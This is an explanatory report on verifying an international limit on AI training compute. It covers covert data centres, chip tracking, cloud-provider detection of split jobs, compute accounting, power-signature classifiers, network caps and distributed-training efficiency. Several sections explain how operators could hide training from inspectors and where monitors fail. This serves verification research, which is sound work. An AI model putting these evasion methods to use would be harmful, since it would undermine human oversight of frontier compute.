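
Even if the range is right, a site of a given size will become more capable over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s and a site with distinctive cooling towers in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 H100s and a site resembling a supermarket in 2024.

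### Staff, whistleblowers and inspectors

Baker and colleagues give satellite images much less weight. They treat them, along with open-source information, as supplements to stronger methods, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, because both have strong precedents and can support many kinds of claim.

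Such methods don't need new technology, so states could start using them quickly. But according to Baker and colleagues, nobody knows how well they would work, because this depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person who knew about a site had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 10% with ten such people and about 95% with 300. A government that chose its staff for loyalty would face a much lower chance of a report. Smaller facilities also employ fewer people and leave fewer records, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so this kind of evidence becomes weaker at the same sizes as the physical signs do.

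Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit declared data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure the chips aren't removed. These inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors can also determine whether a suspicious building holds AI chips, but they first need its address from a satellite image, an informant or some other source.

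Visiting every data centre is hardly a practical substitute for such leads. Scher and Thiergart note that there are hundreds or thousands above about 5 MW, some of which run classified government networks. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power use had nothing to do with AI, so inspectors would spend most of their visits on irrelevant machines.

### Following the chips instead

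Because of these problems, Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory onward than search for buildings. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, since inspectors enter a data centre to find out whether it has AI chips and what they are doing. The chip supply chain is also much narrower than the data-centre industry. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips, compared with the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres in Pilz and Heim's estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

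A tracking system would record where each chip goes after manufacture and check that it stays there. Inspectors and cameras could do the checking. Alternatively, the chip's rough location could be verified by exchanging signals with servers around the world, because the response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. This method needs better security than current chips have, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

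Scher and Thiergart favour both searching for buildings and tracking chips, though they think a focus on data centres may be enough under domestic law, because companies are less able than states to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if tracking stops all new chips from reaching hidden sites, the search for hidden capacity has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins.

That one search would still be difficult, because it would have to find chips sold before tracking began. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips have been smuggled into China. Those chips would be outside the tracking system when it started, and there would be enough of them to fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100e each.

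## How much compute in known data centres could be used without notice

Even when an authority knows where a data centre is, it still has to find out what the chips are computing. An operator could run a forbidden training job among permitted ones, and how much compute it could use without notice depends on what observers can measure.

A cloud company is well placed to monitor its customers because their jobs run on its machines and it already records what each of them uses. An outside inspector has a harder task because the data centre's owner controls the building, the chips and the software. The inspector must either bring instruments that the owner can't tamper with or find a way to check the owner's reports.

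### What a cloud provider can see

Before a job starts, the provider knows how many chips the customer has reserved, of what type and for how long. According to Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026), to keep their equipment running, providers also monitor energy use, the traffic between machines and the data entering or leaving a cluster. Some also track how busy each chip is and how heavily it uses its memory. They don't collect the customer's code or training data, because that would violate the customer's privacy. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), providers' billing and fraud detection systems already supply part of what a regulator would need.

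A customer can't do more computing than it has rented, so the provider always knows the maximum size of a job. But it may not know whether several small jobs are parts of a large one. Seferis and Fist call splitting up a job in this way *compute structuring*, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. The parts could run one after another or at the same time, and under different accounts or at different providers.

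Their method for detecting it rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can record the data described above without violating privacy.
- Providers can verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist's last assumption is that the world is "effectively safe" if a forbidden run would take three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

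A program first compares each job with three limits, on total operations, operations per second, and network speed between machines. It labels a job that exceeds all three as training and a job that exceeds one or two as potential training. A second program then adds up each customer's labelled jobs that ran in sequence, in parallel while exchanging a lot of data, or in a combination of both. If a total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed exceeds the speed limit, the program refers the customer for inspection. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining individual jobs of about 10^24 FLOP or more, to catch training runs split into smaller jobs.

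They don't give a figure for the speed limit, but their three-year rule implies one. For a 10^26 FLOP run to take at least three years, the limit would have to be about 10^18 FLOP/s, the combined peak speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. A customer just below that limit could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. That is far below 10^26 but above 10^24, where the strictest proposed ban starts. To enforce that ban by the same rule, a regulator would have to inspect customers with as few as ten or eleven H100s.

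Even the higher limit would flag many ordinary customers. Renting 1,000 H100s for 100 days costs between $3 million and $4 million at the contract prices Epoch AI reports, and the 9 million H100e on the rental market could in principle serve 9,000 customers of that size. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. They expect few false alarms because so few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many more can afford to rent 1,000 chips.

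The evidence for the method consists of arguments and includes no experiments. For example, Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can only add activity to it, so the records will still show the operations and bandwidth that training needs. They concede that the method would fail if the parts of a job could train while exchanging almost no data.

Some of the assumptions are also doubtful. A system that looks for jobs split across providers has to cover every provider that could host a part. There are at least dozens of cloud companies, though perhaps fewer than ten can host a whole frontier run. Reporting between providers is only partly in place, and it would have to work across jurisdictions to cover the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

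A more modest version may be possible sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) include "compute provisioning audits" among the checks that could be ready in about a year. An auditor would examine how much capacity a cloud company has provided to its customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these audits as medium, and that of comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business as low. Nobody currently uses the audits in export control.

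### Compute accounting

In Baker and colleagues' compute accounting, inspectors estimate the total computing done at a privately owned data centre from trusted instruments, such as electricity meters, and subtract the computing used by declared jobs. The remainder is an upper limit on undeclared use.

The total is hard to estimate because a chip that is switched on may be doing very little arithmetic. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting.

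| Method | What inspectors measure | How much the declared jobs explain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Hours for which each chip was active | The hours the jobs would need if the owner ran them as efficiently as possible |
| Operations | Power draw, converted into operations | The operations the jobs need, plus an allowance for repeated calculations |
| Physical signature | Active hours, and the pattern of power or traffic during them | Only the hours whose pattern matches a job that inspectors have verified |

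The second method needs this allowance because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires.

For the chip-hour method the formula is:

**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)**

A hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s has 24 million chip-hours available over 100 days. Meters show that the chips were active for 22 million of them. The owner declares permitted jobs totalling 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and inspectors confirm that the jobs are real. An H100 can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations in an hour, and the inspectors believe that these jobs could not run at more than 50% utilisation. The declared jobs therefore needed at least 20 million chip-hours. That leaves at most 2 million, about 9% of the active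 time, in which the owner could have performed up to 3.6 × 10^24 undeclared operations at the same 50% utilisation.

This result depends heavily on the assumed 50% utilisation. If the owner's engineers had reached 60%, the declared jobs would have taken only 16.7 million chip-hours, and the owner could have performed about 1.2 × 10^25 undeclared operations, more than three times the estimate at 50%. The inspectors could also wrongly suspect an owner who ran only the declared jobs, because running them at 45% utilisation would leave the same 2 million chip-hours unexplained.

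Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest owners reach the expected efficiency, perhaps with compensation. If the remaining gap is still suspicious, they could ask for an explanation, then investigate further, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. These steps take time, which matters if the forbidden run needs only 100 days.

Inference makes the chip-hour method less precise because it uses so little of a chip's peak speed. If an honest owner achieved 12% of peak speed, the figure Grunewald and Fist assume for an H100, and inspectors thought 24% was achievable, half of the active hours would look unexplained. Inspectors also need a separate way to verify work such as weather simulation, which Baker and colleagues suggest owners could move to ordinary processors.

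### Measuring work from outside the chip

An experiment with two linked V100s, Nvidia chips several generations old, gives a first idea of how accurately inspectors could estimate operations from power draw. Software counted the operations in 88 small training jobs with different settings, and an estimator inferred those counts using only the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them. After calibration on two-thirds of the jobs, its median error on the rest was 15.1%. A version that used power alone did slightly better, at 12.9%, so the other two signals did not help this estimator. A small neural network that used all three reduced the error to 10.4%.

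The experimenter then ran jobs designed to mislead the estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimator missed 41% of the operations. Larger errors may be possible, because one person designed both the estimator and the attacks on it. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, but an inspector would need separate meters that the owner couldn't alter. Every test job was a training job that kept both chips busy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the estimator could find training among other kinds of work.

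An error of 10% matters more at a large site. Colossus 1, the data centre that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, could perform just under 10^27 operations in 100 days, so 10% of its capacity is about 10^26, ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25. To keep undeclared use there below that threshold, inspectors would have to account for 99% of the work. Errors on individual jobs may partly cancel out, but a consistent bias would not.

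It may be easier to recognise training than to count its operations. The current a chip draws varies from moment to moment in a pattern that depends on the job, though total power isn't enough to recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two studies that trained classifiers on labelled examples of different jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's current with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using readings from nine types of chip. Against some disguises the classifiers had not seen, detection fell as low as 48% in the first study and 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp raised theirs to at least 98% with a second test.

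Kimpson's own method needs no examples of forbidden work. He attached a current sensor to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A model trained on the current from idle periods and inference flagged anything that looked different. It detected at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

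At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would probably set off thousands for days. But an ordinary software update might also change the pattern on every chip at once. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million weights and didn't test the detector against an owner who adapts to it.

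The method also depends on the recordings of permitted work. If they leave out some kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant false alarms, and inspectors will know that something is wrong. But if the recordings contain training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any such warning. Inspectors therefore need to be certain what the chips are doing during the recordings.

These experiments give rough values for the share of a declared site's work that could go unnoticed. With power measurements alone, it would be reasonable to assume 10% if the owner does nothing to mislead the inspectors, and 25% to 40% if the owner tries to mislead them. Kimpson's results suggest that matching the pattern of the current could reduce the share to below 1%, but they come from a single chip.

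### Limits on the network

Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical by capping the network traffic between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Training needs much more communication than inference, mainly because copies of the model have to exchange updates after every step. A cap could therefore block most training and leave inference almost unaffected.

Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes per second (MB/s) for each rack, and the model has a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a full update is 10^12 bytes, which would take 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send. An ordinary training step takes on the order of ten seconds, so a 100-day run would normally include about 860,000 updates, but a rack under the cap could send only about 86 in that time.

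*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would send and receive about 1.4 MB/s when answering users. In training, each group would need roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth. A cap of 10 MB/s would allow each group about seven times the bandwidth it needs for inference.

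Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on hardware by measuring the traffic between two machines with two A100 chips each. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, supervised the project.

| Job | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000 to 3,000 MB/s |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
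| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Generating text | About 0.01 MB/s |

A limit of 1 MB/s separated training from inference in every case, including the low-communication method, which exchanges updates only occasionally. But it would slow that method much less than ordinary training. The ordinary run sent more than 10 terabytes, which would take almost four months at 1 MB/s. The low-communication run sent about 100 gigabytes, which would take about 28 hours.

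One inference workload, image generation, came close to the limit with only one request every two seconds, so a busier service might need a higher cap. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit, and inspectors would have to allow that without letting other large transfers through. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because the owner controls the software that measures the traffic. An inspector would need a limiter that the owner can't alter. Such limits are also less effective against training that consists largely of inference.

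A cap between racks doesn't prevent training inside a single rack, but one rack can't do much. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 180 H100e and could perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. That is below the strictest proposed ban's threshold of 10^24, although the rack would pass it if it ran for a year.

### Recomputing a sample of the declared work

Compute accounting works only if the declared jobs are real. Inspectors can check this by rerunning a random sample of them on computers they trust and comparing the results. If they rerun a fraction *p* of the records and the owner has falsified *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

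**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If inspectors rerun one record in 1,000 and the owner has falsified about 2,300, the inspectors have a 90% chance of picking at least one false record. A service that answers millions of requests produces millions of records, so the owner could falsify only a tiny fraction of them before the risk of being caught became high. This assumes that the inspectors choose records at random and recognise a false one when they rerun it.

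Rounding complicates checking a model's reported work by rerunning it, because an honest rerun can give slightly different numbers. *DiFR* (2025) compares each word or word fragment in the output with a trusted recomputation and gives it a score. Inspectors then test whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a way to avoid the problem by running the model entirely in whole-number arithmetic, so that honest reruns match exactly. The paper presents this only as a basis for verification, because a secure protocol would also need rules for choosing which work to sample and a precise account of what a dishonest owner could do.

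Because the sample is small, the computer that checks it doesn't have to be fast. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests that it could use ordinary processors and simple code, which would make it easier to secure.

Owners are unlikely to hand over their models or their customers' messages for such checks. Under the scheme in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the owner keeps the records and the inspector receives only a *hash* of each one, a short code that would no longer match if the owner changed the record. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must enter the matching records into a secure computer that reveals only the result both sides have agreed to disclose.

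A successful rerun shows that a declared job is real, but the chips may have done other work as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this with a device that hashes and timestamps all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The owner must later show that the declared jobs account for that traffic. This would expose undeclared results that left the building, but it wouldn't directly reveal a job whose results stayed inside. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore combines network recording and reruns with resource accounting and memory wiping.

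Baker and colleagues think a small margin of error might require a sensor or network recorder for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. Inspectors could use one per rack if they accepted a larger margin of error. Until someone builds and installs this equipment, inspectors at a declared site will depend mainly on the owner's records and on employees who might report a violation.

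## Whether scattered or weaker hardware can train a large model

Chips that escape monitoring can train a large model only if they can work on it together. An H100e count doesn't measure this, so the formula includes an efficiency factor. This factor is the output of scattered or poorly suited hardware as a share of the output of a purpose-built cluster with the same peak speed.

### What a large run demands of its chips

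During training, the chips must hold the model's weights and, for each weight, several more numbers used to calculate the next update. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a report for MIRI, estimates that 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory in total, can hold at most about 91 billion weights this way. That is about 14 bytes per weight. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would require the memory of about 118 H100s, no matter how long the training took.

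Two stocks of chips with the same H100e count can have very different amounts of memory. By Rahman's figures, Nvidia A100s with the combined speed of 16 H100s have 4,000 GB, while Google TPU v6e chips with that speed have 544 GB, so the A100s could hold a model about seven times as large. But A100s can't train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a developer who trains in 8 bits gets about twice as many operations from H100s as from A100s with the same H100e count.

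The H100-equivalent (H100e) count overstates how much training some chips sold for inference can do, but on Grunewald and Fist's assumptions it somewhat understates how much the H20 can do. With inference hardware, the network connecting the chips is often a bigger obstacle to training than the chips themselves.

In ordinary training, the chips exchange data several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Data-centre links carry 400 gigabits per second or more, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, several thousand times less. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla calculates that ordinary training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of roughly 235,000 updates would take eight days to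 send.

Moving data also limits runs inside a single data centre. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the largest run a developer could complete efficiently in three months with 2024 technology is about 2 × 10^28 operations. Berg and Ho's totals for a pooled national project are around ten times higher, so one run probably couldn't use all the pooled chips efficiently.

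Large runs also have to survive hardware failures. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop all the others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates the effect for chips that each fail once a year. With 150,000 chips, ordinary training does useful work 72% of the time, and with 2.4 million chips only 18%. Each of Meta's chips failed about once every six years, so the simulation is pessimistic for good hardware, but it may be more accurate for old or badly maintained chips.

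### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory. At 14 bytes per weight, it can train a model of fewer than two billion weights by itself. To train a larger one, a developer has to divide the model among many cards, which pass intermediate results to each other throughout the run. Dividing the model becomes relatively easier as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles this traffic but quadruples the arithmetic. Sevilla reports that the start-up Pluralis trained a divided model of 8 billion weights, and one of 7.5 billion on volunteers' hardware, after compressing the traffic up to 100-fold.

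Ordinary processors can have plenty of memory, but they perform far fewer operations per second than AI chips, so training a large model would take enormous numbers of them.

Epoch AI's world totals leave out both kinds of hardware. Even a count of units sold would be a poor guide to how many one actor could gather, so Sevilla looks at what large volunteer projects have achieved. Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. A real training run would achieve less, because its computers would have to wait for each other, which Folding@home's did not.

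Sevilla also makes a comparison with Bitcoin, whose mining network represents about $30 billion of equipment and buildings. The same money would pay for a gigawatt AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. Only the budgets are comparable, since Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train a model.

Weaker hardware is more useful in the later stages of training, such as *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well. Making the attempts is inference, so the machines that do it need little communication. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 such machines for INTELLECT-2, and they supplied four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. About four-fifths of the work in such a run could therefore go to hardware that is poor at training. But INTELLECT-2 started from a finished model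 of 32 billion weights, which had already been through *pretraining*, the communication-heavy first stage.

### Training separate copies

Low-communication methods reduce the traffic in pretraining by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model. Each group trains its copy on different data for a number of steps. The groups then combine what they have learned and start the next round from the same weights. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, they exchange the difference between the old weights and the new ones:

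**combined update = average over all copies of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)**

The software applies the combined update with some momentum from earlier rounds, which produced much better models in the DiLoCo experiments than simply switching to the average of the copies. The copies could run for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cut total traffic 500-fold.

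Each exchange was still large, and the chips sat idle while it took place. According to Clark in *Import AI 398*, Streaming DiLoCo (2025) addressed both problems. The groups send different parts of the model at different times, continue training while they send, and shorten each number to four bits. These changes cut the bandwidth about 100-fold compared with ordinary training, with little effect on quality. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion weights, and only simulated the training speed of models with up to 100 billion.

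In both methods, every group must wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes this requirement. A central program combines updates as soon as a minimum number of groups have sent them, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and lets late groups catch up. In the simulation with 2.4 million chips, the chips spent 86% of their time on useful work when divided into 16 groups, compared with 40% when run as a single group that could shrink to work around failures. The Google team used only thousands of real chips, but found that the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

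### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run completed over the open internet as of March 2026. The table compares it with two earlier runs. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six.

| Run | Weights | Training FLOP | Steps between exchanges | Time spent computing |
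|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 100 | 82% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1 | not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 30 | 94.5% |

Covenant-72B was trained using at most 20 copies of the model at once, 16.9 on average, and each copy needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Its compression method, SparseLoCo, comes from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Of every 4,096 numbers in an update, each copy sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each copy saves the rest and adds it to later updates. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, over connections no faster than 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads.

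The 94.5% in the table is a share of time, so it isn't comparable with utilisation. The published batch size implies that each group of eight B200s performed about 5.2 × 10^18 operations in 20 minutes, or 24% of its 16-bit peak. This utilisation is near the bottom of the normal range for language models. Some of the shortfall may come from groups that finished early and waited for the 20 minutes to end.

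Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much data and released in 2023. It scores 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, but does worse on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Better training data could have made up for losses from the scattered hardware, and they didn't train the same 72-billion-weight model in one cluster for comparison. The run shows that chips linked over the internet can stay busy at this scale, but it doesn't measure how much quality the model loses from being trained this way.

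INTELLECT-1 provides some indirect evidence on quality. It scores about the same on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that was trained with a similar amount of compute. This one comparison can't rule out a moderate loss of quality.

These runs are small by the standards of leading developers. Covenant-72B used about half the compute at which the strictest proposed ban begins. It used about 1/140 of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5 and roughly a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4, both from 2025.

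Other kinds of distributed run can be larger. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, reported a "100b distributed training run" nine months before the Covenant-72B paper. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community runs over the internet from runs that a large company spreads across its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run of the second kind, using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A government that openly redirected its largest data centres could likewise connect a few big sites with fast dedicated links, and would lose much less efficiency than someone with hundreds of small sites.

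### How efficiency falls as copies multiply

The more copies there are, the more they differ, and averaging them then loses some of what each has learned. In experiments that Sevilla cites, going from one copy to eight reduced model quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. He calls this a naive extrapolation, since nobody has trained with anything close to 10,000 copies.

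Sevilla concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but that the projects attempting it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. These projects' largest runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. His doubts about supply apply to volunteers and small companies. A government or large company that already had a hidden stock of chips would face only the technical losses.

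### MIRI's simulator

Rahman built a simulator to estimate those losses for an actor who breaks a treaty using many small sites. Each site has a 100 Mbit/s internet connection and no more than 16 H100e, the level above which MIRI's draft agreement would require registration. The simulator calculates how good a model the sites could train together, then converts that into the compute a single cluster would need to match it.

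The simulator starts from the operations the chips perform and subtracts several losses. Compression removes about 1%, and running many steps between exchanges removes 2% to 10%. Averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart usually causes the largest loss, between 10% and 85%. If one copy is too big for a site, the simulator divides it among several sites and subtracts a further loss for compressing the data that passes between them.

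The table shows the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for each amount of compute, next to the efficiency that Sevilla's factor of 1.5 would imply.

| Equivalent compute in one cluster, FLOP | Small sites | Hardware cost | Efficiency, Rahman | Efficiency, Sevilla's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 0.60 | 0.68 |
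| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The rise to 0.39 in the last row is misleading. There, pairs of sites share each copy and exchange updates every three steps, which reduces drift but seems to leave the chips idle most of the time. The other rows are consistent with chips running for 740 days at 40% utilisation. Under those conditions, the 75,296 H100s in the last row would perform 3.8 × 10^27 operations, 38 times the simulator's result. If this run also lasts 740 days, its overall efficiency is only about 0.03.

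Rahman chose 740 days because a very long run is eventually overtaken by a later one with better chips and methods. At current rates of progress, this happens to runs longer than about four and a half months, but he assumes that a treaty would slow progress enough to make two years worthwhile. He says even six-month runs would far exceed the thresholds, but the 34 sites in the table would not, since they would reach only about 2.5 × 10^24 in that time. Most of his runs also use 8-bit arithmetic. To match them in 100 days at 16 bits, an actor would need about 15 times as many chips, before allowing for the extra losses from using more sites.

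The simulator's results for large runs are mostly extrapolation. Rahman fitted its main losses to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, and he extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. He treats Covenant-72B as support for the simulator, and it did confirm that chips can stay busy despite slow connections. It also showed that developers could compress updates much more than he had assumed. But it had no controlled comparison, so it can't confirm his estimate of the loss from averaging, which matters most. He also assumes that the actor has enough fresh training data, which at 10^26 operations means tens of trillions of words and word fragments.

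A second penalty is lower model quality. Because a small site can't hold a large model, the actor has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the run listed at 10^25 would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient run of 6.4 × 10^24, and that the run listed at 10^26 would match an efficient run of 2.1 × 10^25. He considers this penalty too harsh when the extra training is modest, because developers often prefer smaller models that are cheaper to use.

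### The memory limit

MIRI changed its draft agreement because of the simulator. The original rule required registration of any set of chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips counted as networked if they were in the same place, had links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second in total, or worked together on the same job, so scattered training was already a violation. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the owner of a small site could deny that it was part of anything larger.

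The rule also had no memory limit. Fifty A100s count as 15.8 H100e, just below the compute limit, yet they have three times the memory of 16 H100s and can hold a much larger model. The new wording in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers any cluster with "computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents" and sets the memory limit at 1,280 GB. This reduces the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion.

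In its April post, MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's full report, published in May, gives the same increase in sites but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 operations. Rahman's cost figure is the better one to use because it is tied to a specific run size.

Both figures apply only to the middle of the range. The cheapest arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 in Rahman's table use sites with exactly 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total and so don't exceed the new limit. The change therefore adds nothing to the cost of a run at 10^24, where the draft agreement's ban begins.

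### A range for the efficiency factor

The right factor depends first on whether the question is if a run crosses a legal compute threshold or how capable the resulting model would be. Operations wasted when copies of the model drift apart still count toward a threshold. Rahman's 34 sites, for example, would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to get the benefit of 10^25, and all 2.7 × 10^25 would count. Only idle time reduces the total. INTELLECT-1 spent 82% of its time computing and Covenant-72B 94.5%, so real runs support a factor of 0.8 to 0.95 for deciding whether a scattered run crosses a threshold, though only with up to 20 copies.

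For estimating how capable the resulting model could be, the factor is lower and depends on the number of copies:

| Number of copies | Efficiency factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 0.55 to 0.85 | Experiments, mostly on models far below frontier size |
| About 30 to 600 | 0.15 to 0.5 | Extrapolation from those experiments |
| Thousands | 0.03 to 0.2 | Extrapolation far beyond any completed run |

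An analyst who doesn't know the number of copies could reasonably use 0.15 to 0.85, and treat 0.03 as possible if the sites are very small. A few hidden sites of 10,000 H100e each belong in the first row, because each could hold a whole copy of a very large model. The experiments behind that row used much smaller models. Larger models seem to lose less when copies drift apart, so the true figure for a few big sites could be near the top of the range, but no published run has tested this at frontier scale.

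## Combining the factors into one estimate

Most published work estimates one factor of the formula at a time. The most direct estimate of several factors together is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that lays out Plan A, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence) to a secret project before a US-China agreement took effect, with a median of 1.5 million H100e.

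### What the Plan A estimate assumes

The range applies only if China competently carries out the diversion, starting one year before the agreement, and the United States competently carries out Plan A's policies. The diversion counts as successful if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. This test is lenient because American intelligence agencies could strongly suspect a violation well before they had unambiguous evidence. China could safely divert less if the United States were willing to act on suspicion, and could probably divert more with a longer head start.

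To convert the percentages into chips, an analyst needs to know the size of the world's stock at the time. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gives about 200 million H100e for the start of 2029, ten times the total sold by the end of 2025. With that stock, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median is 0.75% of the stock. The stock may be larger by the time governments have finished counting it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that 0.001% of the scenario's world compute is about 2,800 H100e, which implies a total of 280 million and puts the median nearer 0.5%. Both totals are plausible, since cumulative sales will reach about 260 million by the end of 2028 if annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from the 10 million H100e sold in 2025.

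As a percentage, the Plan A estimate looks low compared with the smuggling that has already happened. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 and more than twice the top of the Plan A range. The two estimates overlap in number of chips, since Epoch AI's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. But if smugglers kept taking 3% of a growing stock, they would have diverted more than 6 million H100e by 2029. The Plan A estimate therefore seems to assume either that American enforcement gets much better or that China could not gather most of the smuggled chips into one secret project.

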